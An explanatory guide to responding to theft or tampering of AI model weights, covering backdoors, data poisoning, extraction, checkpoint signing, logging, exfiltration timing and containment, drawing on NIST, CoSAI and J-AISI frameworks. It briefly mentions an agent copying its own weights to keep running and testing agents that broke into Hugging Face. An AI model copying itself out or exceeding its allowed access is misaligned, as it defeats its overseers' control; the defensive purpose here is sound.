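# Responding to the theft or tampering of an AI model: containment, retraining and redeployment

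## Stolen models, altered models and the stages of a response

An AI model in service is a set of computer files containing a very large collection of numbers and the software that runs it. An intruder or a dishonest employee can copy or change those files, or change the data from which the model learns. Incident response is the part of computer security that deals with such events once somebody notices them. The people responsible stop the damage, work out what happened, restore the service and tell those affected. Security teams developed these routines for stolen databases, ransomware and hijacked accounts. Much of the routine also works for AI models, but alterations can be very hard to detect because engineers cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its numbers as they would a program's source code. Recovery can also be slower, since rebuilding a large model can take months of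 computation, while reinstalling a server takes hours.

### What an attacker can take or change

The numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they determine how the model behaves. The running example is a language model with one trillion parameters of one byte each. Its weights take up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without permission. They also gain white-box access, which means they can compute attacks on the model directly from its weights instead of guessing at attacks through a chat window.

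Developers save a model's weights many times, both during training and at release, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Twenty checkpoints of the example model take up twenty terabytes, probably spread over several storage systems, and any of the late ones would be worth stealing. Developers can also use checkpoints to restore the model after an attack. A known-good checkpoint is one that the evidence places before the tampering and that the attacker could not reach, because an attacker with permission to overwrite an earlier copy may have altered it too.

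The serving stack is everything besides the weights that shapes a deployed model's answers: the inference software that runs the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task), filters, and connected tools such as a search engine or a code runner. An attacker who rewrites the system prompt or switches off a filter changes the answers without altering the model's weights.

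*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. It assumes that the finished model moves into operation and that data from operation come back for further training. An attacker who can only influence the live service may therefore be able to affect the next version of the weights. To trace such an attack afterwards, a developer needs data lineage, a record of which data entered which training step and when.

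### Weaknesses and incidents, secrecy and integrity

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance on incident response from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), usually cited as SP 800-61 revision 3. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit or trigger by accident. An incident is an event that, without legal authorisation, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An actual or imminent breach of the law or of security policy also counts. For example, if every employee can read a storage folder containing a checkpoint of the example model, the organisation has a vulnerability. An incident has also occurred if the logs show that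 an account with no reason to use the folder read the whole terabyte on Sunday night. If the logs are poor, the organisation can't tell whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

Unlike most software vulnerabilities, a vulnerability in the model itself may not have a patch. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, point out that earlier versions of a model may share the flaw, such as a susceptibility to some hostile input. In that case, reverting to an earlier version does not remove the flaw, and building a resistant model may be hard.

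Security professionals sort incidents by what the victim loses: confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (the assurance that nobody has changed anything) or availability. Theft of a model, meaning unauthorised copying of its weights, is a loss of confidentiality. So is extraction, in which the attacker never gets the files but uses the model's answers to queries to recover part of it or train an imitation. Kiribuchi and colleagues list what researchers have recovered this way: a model's architecture, training settings, parameters, decision boundaries, or only its overall input–output behaviour. Extraction resembles distillation, a routine method by which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish the two by intent and legitimacy, and many providers' terms of service forbid distillation of their models.

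Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, training data or serving stack, and it compromises the model's integrity. Altering the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. A common aim of tampering is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the input. A model with a backdoor can therefore pass every ordinary test.

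An intruder who had permission to read a model's weights may also have had permission to change them, so a confirmed theft is a reason to check for tampering. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe an unusual case, Rowhammer, an attack on a computer's physical memory that researchers have used both to leak models and to make them malfunction. They assume that ordinary defences against unauthorised access are in place and cover only attacks specific to AI. That scope is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their guide, one of the main ones on attacks on AI systems, does not cover someone copying the weights with a stolen password.

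### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

An organisation can undo tampering if it has a clean copy of the model, but it cannot undo a theft. Nearly every later decision depends on this difference.

The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, because the password only opens a system that the owner controls. But a thief can run stolen weights on their own machines, where nothing the developer does to its remaining copies has any effect. The thief can also duplicate the weights, sell them, or train away the model's refusals.

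Retraining (training again, from scratch or from a known-good checkpoint) therefore has different effects after tampering and after theft. After tampering, it can remove the cause if the data are clean this time. After a theft, it gives the developer's own customers a different model, but the thief keeps the old one. Retraining may still help, because attacks that the thief computes on the stolen copy might work less well against a model that differs from it. Experiments are needed to measure how much less.

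Restoring a clean copy may not fully undo tampering either. The model in service behaves properly again, but the altered model's past answers remain, including any code that customers have built into their products. The clean copy may also be old. If poisoned data entered a tenth of the way through training, the last clean checkpoint preserves about a tenth of the work, and the developer must pay to redo the rest.

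### The NIST response cycle

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's incident guidance back to 1991. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced it in 2025. They write that when the old cycle was in use, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished responding within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their version uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, identify and protect continue whether or not there has been an incident, while detect, respond and recover make up the response itself. Teams apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them, without waiting for the response to end.

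The guidance no longer includes detailed procedures, because these change too quickly and vary too much between organisations for a fixed document. It mentions AI only in a list of risks. The examples below apply its functions to the one-terabyte model.

Govern covers strategy, expectations and policy. An incident response policy usually states which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. For the example model, the policy would name a person who may take it offline at any hour without first calling a meeting.

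Identify means knowing what the organisation has and what could happen to it. For example, an AI developer might keep an inventory of checkpoints that lists the owner, sensitivity and location of each. Without one, responders cannot work out which copies of a model an intruder's account could open.

The Protect function covers safeguards. Under it, the developer keeps a known-good checkpoint in storage that no account on the training cluster can write to. Making, protecting and testing backups is the only item under Protect that Nelson and colleagues rate as a high priority for incident response.

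Detect covers monitoring and analysis, including watching for data leaving the organisation and for signs of tampering. A useful alarm compares a hash of the weights that a server has loaded with the hash recorded at release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any byte of the file will in practice change it. The comparison catches alterations to the stored weights but not poisoned training data, because the model was already poisoned when the developer recorded its hash.

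Respond covers incident management, investigation, communication and containment. Containment means stopping further loss or harm before anyone fully understands the cause. In the example, before the team knows how the attacker got in, it revokes the suspicious account, cuts the storage system's outbound connections and, if it suspects tampering, withdraws the model.

Recover means restoring what the incident affected. Nelson and colleagues want the team to inspect a backup for signs of compromise before using it, and to inspect the restored system and fix the root cause before the system goes live. A team can recover a tampered model through rollback, repair or retraining. Rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier version. Repair changes the affected model without rebuilding it, through further training, unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour)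 or direct editing. The team then needs separate evidence that the repair worked. Retraining is the slow and expensive option. Redeployment is the final step in each case, when the resulting model goes back into service.

A pure theft leaves little work for the recover function, because the developer's model is intact and may never have gone out of service. Instead, the developer mainly has to contain the breach, find out how much was taken, notify the relevant parties, and work out what the thief can now do.

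Megas and colleagues review the incident response cycle item by item and leave much of it unchanged for the protection of AI systems. They expect existing containment methods to work, though they stress that incidents an AI system itself initiates can move faster than people do. They also refer to standard practice for removing the cause and notifying those affected. They give their top priority rating to root-cause analysis, for which an organisation may need new expertise and tools, and to preserving evidence such as the dataset version, the training settings and the date of training. Their guidance on recovery is thin, although recovery involves the most expensive decision in the process. They warn that it may not be straightforward, mention retraining, and advise defining triggers for rolling back an AI component, but this advice concerns AI tools that defenders use. For other AI systems,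 the same entry refers to standard practice.

The draft was developed through workshops and public working sessions, so its ratings are based on expert judgement rather than test results. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager said in May 2026 that she expected the profile "sometime this summer", subject to agency approval, together with guidance on security controls for different kinds of AI system.

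### Attacks on AI and harm caused by AI

The term "AI incident" covers much more than stolen and altered models. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories at a NIST workshop in May 2026 (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first covers attacks on AI, in which an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of information on any of them. Their examples include model theft, data poisoning, and compromise of the supply chain or of the infrastructure a model runs on. The second covers harm from the use or failure of AI without any such compromise, through either misuse (such as help with a bioweapon) or malfunction (such as hallucinations, or a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions).

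Theft and tampering belong in the first category. Extraction can fall into both, because Raunak and Cihon include under misuse the case of a threat actor who uses distillation to train an uncensored version of a model. The same queries compromise the developer's secrecy and expose the public to a harm caused by AI. A theft can also fall into both categories once the thief uses the model. The categories are more useful for deciding which team leads the response than for deciding which consequences to consider.

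A definition of an AI incident can exclude theft. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran its first exercise on AI incidents as a tabletop exercise, in which the responsible people talk through their decisions in a scripted incident. The definition used there, as SecurityWeek quoted it, begins much like Raunak and Cihon's but adds that the incident must be serious enough "to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and must require intervention. Quietly copying a model doesn't disrupt its behaviour, so an organisation that used this definition as its threshold for declaring an incident might not count the theft of its most valuable asset as one.

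Public records are a poor guide to how common attacks are. Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, reported on an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. Of these, 95% involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did. The figures don't cover anything after 2021, and because they come from media reports, they would miss any theft that the victim kept quiet or never noticed.

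NIST has planned separate work on each category. For attacks on AI, it plans to start by updating its existing incident response practices. It also announced that the workshop's results would inform future guidelines. Until those guidelines appear, an organisation has to combine the general cycle with whichever AI-specific framework it chooses. The types of incident below call for different responses because they differ in what the organisation loses and whether it can get it back.

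| Incident | What the organisation loses | Can it reverse the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copied | Secrecy of the whole model. The thief can run it, modify it and compute attacks on it. | No. The organisation can stop further copying and limit the consequences. |
| Behaviour extracted | Secrecy of part of the model, or exclusive use of its abilities. | No, for answers that the attacker has already collected. Blocking accounts can stop or slow further collection. |
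| Training data poisoned | Integrity of every model trained on the data, including later versions built on those models. | Yes, if a checkpoint predates the bad data or the developer can clean the data and retrain. The cost grows with the amount of training to repeat. |
| Weights altered | Integrity of the altered checkpoint and of every copy made from it. | Yes, by rollback to a known-good checkpoint. Copies that outsiders have downloaded stay altered. |
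| Serving stack altered | Integrity of the deployed model's answers and of its actions through tools. The weights may be untouched. | Usually yes, by rebuilding the stack from clean software and settings. Actions that the system has already taken may be permanent. |

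## What must be in place before an incident

An organisation that discovers an intruder has to work with the copies and records it already holds. It can't log last month's file reads after the fact, and it can't make a clean backup of a model that somebody has already altered. Several bodies have published frameworks for responding to AI incidents since 2023, but none of these frameworks covers theft or tampering all the way from discovery to recovery, so an organisation has to write part of the plan itself.

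### An inventory of every copy

The inventory lists each place where the weights exist. For the one-terabyte example model, it covers the twenty checkpoints and the copies on inference servers, in backups, in researchers' own folders and with any outside company that hosts or tests the model. It also includes fine-tuned versions, because a thief who takes one gets most of what the original contains.

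Each entry needs an owner, a hash, a list of accounts that can read the files and a list of accounts that can change them. Responders can use the second list to decide whether they need to check for tampering as well as theft. Both lists should include automated accounts, and administrators who could grant themselves access.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework has more operational detail than its counterparts, and its preparation checklist includes a complete inventory of production models with their owners, data, risks and criticality. Taken literally, that would cover the version of the example model that customers use but leave out most of the twenty checkpoints. The list to follow is the broader one in a table elsewhere in the framework, which includes datasets,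 prompts and model artefacts in general.

### Signing a checkpoint and checking the signature

A hash recorded at release shows whether a file has changed, but an intruder who can overwrite the weights may be able to overwrite the recorded hash too. A digital signature would still reveal the change in that case. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published OMS, a specification for signing models, along with commands for signing and verifying them.

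To sign a model, signing software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then uses the developer's private key, a secret number, to compute a signature over the manifest, and saves the signature in a separate file. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

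To verify the model, a server recomputes the hash of each file it has received and checks the manifest's signature with the developer's public key. It accepts the files only if every hash matches the one in the manifest and the signature is valid. It also checks the certificate that ties the public key to the developer's name, following the chain of certificates up to a root certificate it already trusts. A server that can hash two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes to hash the example model.

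The check only helps if something enforces it. An October 2026 CoSAI post opens with a team that puts an unsigned model from a public hub into production through a pipeline that has no step to reject it. Inference servers should refuse to load any model that fails verification and raise an alarm when they do.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. An intruder who controls the release process can get an altered model signed in the normal way, and one who steals the private key can sign anything. Developers can make the key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. OpenSSF's documentation covers signing through PKCS#11, the standard interface to such devices. An intruder can also swap the current model for an older one whose signature is still valid, so servers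 need a list of the versions they may load.

Signing a model does very little against theft. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* lists detecting unauthorised distribution as a benefit of signing, and a signed record could help a developer show that files posted online are its own. But a thief can delete the signature file, and even a little further training changes the hashes.

### Clean copies and a fallback model

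CoSAI's framework advises organisations to make secure backups of their models and regularly test that they can restore them. Developers should keep an offline copy behind credentials that nobody uses for daily work, so that an intruder who captures an engineer's or ordinary administrator's account can't reach it. They also need backups of several ages, because if someone poisoned the training data three months ago, last week's backup is affected too.

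A copy of the example model's one terabyte of weights is enough to roll back and return the model to service, but not to resume training exactly where it stopped. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the developer needs to save these too. At four bytes each, they come to 2 × 4 × 10¹² bytes, or eight terabytes. Each copy should also include the matching system prompt, adapters, filters and inference software, since the restored weights may behave differently with newer versions of these.

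Backups protect a model's integrity, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Encrypting the offline copies and dividing the key between two people reduces that risk. It also makes recovery slower, or impossible if one of the two leaves without handing over their half.

One containment measure in CoSAI's framework is to swap the affected model for a safe snapshot. This requires a fallback model that is ready to run, with hardware reserved for it and customers' software already tested against it. The fallback should share as little as possible with the model it replaces, because two versions trained on the same poisoned data, or fine-tuned from the same altered checkpoint, can carry the same backdoor. An older and weaker model may be the safer choice, and for some services a person may have to take over from the model.

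### Data lineage

Suppose the developer trains the example model for 100 days and saves one of the twenty checkpoints every five days. An investigator then finds that someone poisoned one file of training text. If the lineage records show that the training run first read this file on day 62, the developer can return to the checkpoint from day 60 and repeat 40 days of training. Without such records, the developer may know only that the file arrived in storage on day 12. The latest checkpoint it can trust is then the one from day 10, so it has to repeat 90 days.

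Useful lineage records include each file's hash, source and arrival time, and the training steps that used it. They should also cover data from the live service. In its framework, CoSAI asks developers to track which users' inputs enter later training sets.

Signatures can protect a model's lineage records. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes an integrity claim, which ties a model to a particular hash, from a provenance claim, which states the process that produced it. If the developer signs the lineage as a provenance claim when training ends, an intruder who gains access later can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

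### Logs that outlast the intruder

Suppose an intruder takes over an engineer's account on 1 June, and the security team notices 90 days later, on 30 August. The account could read all twenty checkpoints. The storage system logs changes to files but not reads, and the network team deletes its traffic records after 30 days. The security team finds no large transfer in the remaining records, but it can't tell whether the intruder copied the checkpoints during the first 60 days. Copying all twenty over a one-gigabit connection would have taken only about 44 hours.

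The team now has to decide, without evidence, whether to treat the model as stolen. It may spend heavily responding to a theft that never happened, or carry on as normal while somebody else runs the model. If the storage system had logged reads, a single search would have shown which checkpoints the account opened and when.

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), sorts an organisation's capabilities by whether it can observe what an AI system is doing and whether it can control it. J-AISI uses the term "limited observation" for an organisation that can control a system but not observe it, and expects such an organisation to overreact because it can't identify the cause of an incident.

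The logs have to reach back to the start of the intrusion. If an intruder goes unnoticed for D days and the team needs another I days to secure the logs, the organisation must keep them for at least D + I days. D should be based on intrusions that went unnoticed for a long time, because logs kept only for the average time would only partly cover many intrusions. CoSAI's framework recommends setting retention objectives when designing a system, but gives no period. It also lists ten kinds of monitoring data and twelve attributes to record, including prompts, outputs, response times and tool calls, but does not specifically include reads of a stored checkpoint. A careful engineer might take the general entries for authorisation events and data access patterns to cover them.

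MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's 2026 workshop on AI incidents pointed to a conflict between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Records of checkpoint reads contain no customer conversations and take up little space. If the example model consists of 200 files and servers load it fifty times a day, the log gains 10,000 entries a day. At 500 bytes per entry, a year of logs takes up less than two gigabytes. An organisation can therefore keep the read records for years and delete prompts much sooner.

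Logs must also be protected from an intruder who tries to alter or delete them. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and for preserving weights and intermediate checkpoints as evidence. The article's legal advice is to reconcile this preservation with existing deletion schedules before an incident. Training systems often delete old checkpoints automatically to save space, so the plan should name someone who can switch that off.

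### Authority to act, and written triggers

In the sample table of responsibilities in CoSAI's framework, an incident commander has final authority over taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the work. The commander consults the legal department and keeps the communications team informed. Putting one person in charge is right, but the consultation is poorly suited to an emergency because getting a lawyer's opinion at night or on a weekend can take longer than an attacker needs to copy the weights. The lawyers can give their advice when the organisation writes the plan, and the commander can inform them after acting. The plan should also name deputies so that somebody with the authority is always available.

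Withdrawing a model without waiting for approval can be justified even when the model is probably not compromised. The usual objection is that people with this power will cause needless outages, and J-AISI is also concerned about organisations suspending whole systems when a narrower measure would do. The two risks can be roughly compared. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary outage, L the cost of the extra harm from leaving a compromised model in service until approval arrives, and p the probability that the model is compromised. Acting at once costs less on average when (1 − p) × C < p × L, or p > C ÷ (C + L). With invented figures of $200,000 for C and $4.8 million for L, the threshold is 4%, so a duty officer who is only 10% sure should withdraw the model. L is a guess, but the organisation can debate it before an incident.

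Taking a model offline does not stop someone from copying its weights from storage, so the people who can take it offline also need authority to revoke accounts, cut a storage system's outside connections and pause training runs.

Written triggers spare them from having to judge each case from scratch. CoSAI's framework asks organisations to define decision thresholds and leaves the content to them. For the example model, the triggers might look like this:

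| Trigger | What the duty officer may do without asking |
|---|---|
| A server receives weights that fail the signature check | Withdraw the server, and switch to the fallback model if others fail too |
| An account with no recorded need reads a whole checkpoint | Revoke the account and cut the storage system's outbound connections |
| Someone changes the system prompt, a filter or an adapter outside the release process | Restore the last approved settings and freeze further releases |
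| Unapproved data turns up in a training set | Pause the runs that use it and stop the automatic deletion of older checkpoints |
| A researcher reports a weakness that would let outsiders read or change a checkpoint | Close the access route and have someone search the logs for earlier use of it |

Nobody has published a test of such triggers for stolen or altered models, so the organisation has to adjust them after false alarms and rehearsals.

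### What the published frameworks supply

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides an early framework for what a developer can do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. The options range from restricting particular users or features to withdrawing the model entirely. All of them depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so none of them works on a stolen copy.

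CoSAI's framework of October 2025 classes both model theft and backdoors as incidents. It lists "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook, a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident. *Defending AI Systems*, CoSAI's announcement of the framework, presents the playbook library as one of the framework's most valuable parts. But none of the library's six playbooks deals with stolen weights. The closest one covers the abuse of cloud credentials, which is one way for an intruder to reach a checkpoint. Four of the others cover hostile prompts or poisoned memory and reference documents.

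The remaining playbook deals with poisoned training data and has two working steps. A program scans the dataset for odd labels or shifts in distribution, using an anomaly threshold of 0.85, and a person then reviews the scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The workflow stops there because CoSAI designed it as a detection playbook, but no other playbook covers the response. The playbook for attacks on an agent's memory also covers isolating the session, analysing the injected entries and deleting them. For poisoned training data, the framework's general tables recommend removing the bad data and rolling back to a secure version, but they don't explain how to tell which version is secure, which a team needs to know once it has confirmed poisoning.

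Later publications don't seem to have filled these gaps. CoSAI (2026) still listed the October 2025 framework among its latest research in July, and no post on its blog up to early October 2026 announced a new version. Contributors could add playbooks to the project's public code repository without an announcement, so it is worth checking there before writing a new one.

J-AISI's book, dated January 2026, is a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures to future guides. Its definition of an AI incident requires the system's behaviour to deviate from ethical norms or safety standards. That fits many cases of tampering, but a theft that doesn't change the system's behaviour would count only as a cybersecurity incident, which the book defines separately. J-AISI's two criteria, whether a system can be observed and whether it can be controlled, are still useful for thinking about theft.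 The developer can do neither with a copy on a thief's machines, so the copy falls into the category J-AISI considers most dangerous.

For planning, the most useful part of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, is its list of evidence to preserve. The profile was still a preliminary draft in March 2026. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that the agency planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but no announcement of one surfaced in news coverage from August onwards. It may appear under another name, because an executive order now directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

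The ten practices of October 2026 are more concrete, but they address agents that depart from their instructions on their own. The agencies count anything a planted backdoor makes a model do as instructed behavior, so they do not class tampering by an outsider as a control incident. They do warn that an agent might copy its own weights to keep running, and their advice to rebuild from verified weights, code and tool settings would suit a tampered model just as well.

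EN 304 223, a baseline standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires an inventory of assets and recovery plans adapted to attacks on AI. It also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. An auditor can check for these things, but a standard of this kind doesn't specify which checkpoint responders should restore.

NIST's planned revision of its general incident guidance could eventually supply the missing procedures. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering devoting one part of the revision to cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and that it may extend its log-management guidance to cover provenance and events in a model's life cycle. NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

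## The first hours: confirming the incident and containing it

The first sign of an incident is usually ambiguous, such as an alarm or a customer's complaint that the model has started giving odd answers. The duty officer has to log the signal, preserve evidence, judge how serious the incident is and stop further loss, normally in that order. If someone is still copying the weights, however, the officer should stop the copying first.

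### Signs of theft

The most direct sign of theft is an account that reads a whole checkpoint without a known reason. An alarm on every read would be useless, because inference servers legitimately load the one-terabyte example model fifty times a day, or 18,250 times a year. Ignoring the accounts listed in the inventory would prevent most of these false alarms. But if one legitimate read in 500 comes from an unlisted account, such as one for a new evaluation job or a researcher who has just changed teams, there would still be 36 or 37 false alarms a year.

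It also misses an intruder who has taken over the inference service's own account, because that account reads the weights all day. To catch one, the team has to check where the data went. An inference server should load the weights into memory and send out only answers.

The second sign of theft is a large outbound transfer. Off-site backups, moves between cloud regions and dataset releases look much the same as theft on a traffic graph, but a calendar of planned transfers clears up most of these cases within minutes. Filters that judge a destination by its reputation help less, because it is easier to disguise where data is going than how much each machine sends. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The IT firm noze points out in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline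 of the intrusion* (2026) that the agents' traffic ran through ordinary public services with excellent reputations.

The third sign is unusual use of a credential, meaning a valid password or access token is used from a new place, at a strange hour or by a program that doesn't normally use it. Travelling employees and reconfigured software cause many false alarms. The security company Rapid7 recommends watching the jobs that process datasets for unexpected access to password stores, internal interfaces and the cloud services that issue credentials to machines. Such access has fewer innocent explanations because these jobs have a narrow task, although an updated software library may start making such requests.

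### Signs of tampering

A hash mismatch is the strongest sign of tampering because it proves that the file differs from the one the developer released, but it doesn't prove that anybody meant harm. An interrupted download or a failing disk can also cause a mismatch, as can an engineer converting the weights to a different number format and forgetting to record the new hash. The officer can fetch the file again and compare it with the offline copy. If the second download matches, the fault probably lay in the transfer. If it doesn't, and no engineer can account for the change, the officer should assume tampering.

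Unexplained deployments are another sign. CoSAI recommends logging every deployment, update and shutdown, as well as the model version that produced each answer, so that responders can notice when somebody has swapped the model. Most unexplained deployments will turn out to be an urgent fix that skipped the release process, an automatic rollback, or an experiment that shows some users a different version. Responders can treat the change as a false alarm if a named engineer confirms it through a separate channel. A message from the engineer's own account isn't enough, since an intruder may control it.

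Changed behaviour is the weakest sign, but it is often the only one that outsiders can see. Answers vary from one run to the next, and they also change when users ask about new things, when the documents the model searches change, or when engineers update the inference software. A fixed set of test questions removes some of this variation. Suppose the model refused 98% of 1,000 harmful requests in repeated tests at release. Chance alone gives a single later run a standard deviation of at most √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A fall to 97.5% could easily be chance, but a fall to 96% is more than four standard deviations and needs an explanation. A normal score doesn't rule out tampering, because a backdoor won't affect the score if its trigger is missing from the test questions.

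### How long it takes to copy a model

Defenders have as long to stop a theft as the thief needs to copy the checkpoint. Copying S bytes over a connection that carries B bits per second takes t = 8S ÷ B seconds, because a byte has eight bits. For the example model, S is 10¹².

| Outbound speed | Time to copy the whole model | Amount copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 4.5 TB, or four and a half copies |
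| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 450 GB, or 45% of the model |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 45 GB, or 4.5% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.45 GB, or 0.045% |

At 10 Gbit/s, the thief finishes copying the model before a sleeping engineer can wake up and log in, so only an automatic cut-off is fast enough. For example, it could block any machine that has sent more than ten gigabytes outside the network within an hour. At 100 Mbit/s, people have time to look at the evidence before cutting the connection.

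An organisation can also use the formula in reverse to choose a limit. Suppose it wants no more than a tenth of the model to leave before somebody intervenes. If it can count on a response within 24 hours, the limit is 0.1 × 8 × 10¹² ÷ 86,400, or about 9.3 Mbit/s. If nobody looks at the alarms between Friday evening and Monday morning, a gap of 64 hours, the limit falls to about 3.5 Mbit/s.

The outbound limit on the inference servers can't be as low as the calculation suggests, because they also have to send answers to customers. A service that sends a thousand answers a second at 2,000 bytes each needs 16 Mbit/s, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the whole model in under six days. These servers therefore need closer monitoring. The storage system that holds the other nineteen checkpoints doesn't serve customers, so its outbound limit can be close to zero.

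These figures somewhat overstate the defender's advantage. A thief can round each weight from eight bits to four before sending it, which halves the copying time and usually reduces the model's quality only slightly. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits, since a thief with ten machines can use ten connections at once. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

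### Keeping evidence while the clock runs

Containment tends to destroy evidence. Switching off a server erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's program, records of open connections and the keys that decrypt stolen files. Reinstalling the server erases the disk as well. But waiting until investigators have collected everything they want gives the intruder more time.

A snapshot, which is a copy of a machine's disk and sometimes its memory at one moment, eases the conflict between containing the incident quickly and preserving evidence. Many cloud systems can start a disk snapshot within seconds while the machine keeps running. The team can then shut down or rebuild the machine without losing the disk's original state. CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment.

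That order works well for suspected tampering, but it is risky when a transfer is under way. Copying two terabytes of server memory at five gigabytes a second takes 400 seconds. In that time, a 10 Gbit/s connection carries 500 gigabytes, or half the example model. The officer should first cut the machine's network connection, using a firewall outside the machine, and then take the snapshot. The machine stays on, so its memory remains largely intact. Some evidence may be lost if a careful intruder has written a program that erases itself when it loses contact, but protecting the rest of the weights matters more.

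The snapshot should include whatever the organisation would otherwise overwrite:

- the weights as they are now, with their hash, in storage where no server can load them by accident;
- the system prompt, filters, adapters and software versions in use;
- the prompts and raw answers that raised suspicion, since the model may not give the same answer twice;
- the access and traffic logs, with automatic deletion switched off.

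Responders should record who made each copy of the evidence, when they made it, and the copy's hash, so that investigators can later show that nobody has altered it. The incident log should separate observations from conclusions. For example, "Account 14 read 200 files at 02:14" is an observation, while "the model has been stolen" is a conclusion that may turn out to be wrong. People who join the response later tend to treat an early guess as a finding if the log doesn't mark it as a guess.

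### Judging severity

An early severity rating should depend on what the intruder could have done, because working out what they actually did from the logs will take days. The officer needs to know which checkpoints the account could open, whether it could change them or only read them, and whether the intrusion is ongoing. A compromised account with write access to the release system calls for a stronger response than one that could only read a single old checkpoint, even if the alarms look the same.

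One alarm alone rarely justifies drastic action. Suppose a real thief would set off the alarm for unlisted accounts once in ten years. Given the 36.5 false alarms a year from those accounts, the chance that any one alarm is a theft is 0.1 ÷ 36.6, or about 0.3%. Suppose the same machine has also sent an unusual amount of data outside within the hour. If that happens in 80% of thefts and 1% of innocent cases, it multiplies the odds of theft by 80 and raises the probability to about 18%.

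As with the earlier rule for withdrawing a model, a measure is justified when p > C ÷ (C + L), where C is now the cost of taking the measure needlessly and L is the loss it would prevent. Suppose a theft would cause a loss of $10 million. Revoking the account and cutting the storage system's outbound connections for a while might cost $20,000, which gives a threshold of 0.2%, so the first alarm is enough. Stopping all training for a day might cost $500,000, which gives a threshold of nearly 5%, so the officer should wait for the second signal. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact size. The officer should take cheap measures after a single alarm, and systems that combine alarms are worth paying for because they let the officer justify expensive measures sooner.

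### Containment measures and their costs

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Further use of the accounts and tokens that the team knows about | Locks out their owners and breaks automated jobs. Sessions already open may continue, and the intruder may have created other accounts. |
| Cut outbound traffic | Copying over the network and remote control of the intruder's programs | Interrupts backups, software updates and any tool that uses the internet. Does not stop a portable drive. |
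| Freeze training and deployment | The spread of poisoned data or altered weights into new versions | Leaves expensive hardware idle and delays urgent fixes along with everything else. |
| Withdraw the model | Harmful answers and actions from a model that somebody may have altered | Leaves customers with the fallback model or with nothing. Does not affect a stolen copy. |

Pausing a training run on 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each costs $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day, because the organisation is still paying for the idle processors. Resuming from the latest checkpoint preserves the work done up to that point. If poisoned data may have entered the run, the case for pausing is stronger, because any training done after that data entered may have to be repeated.

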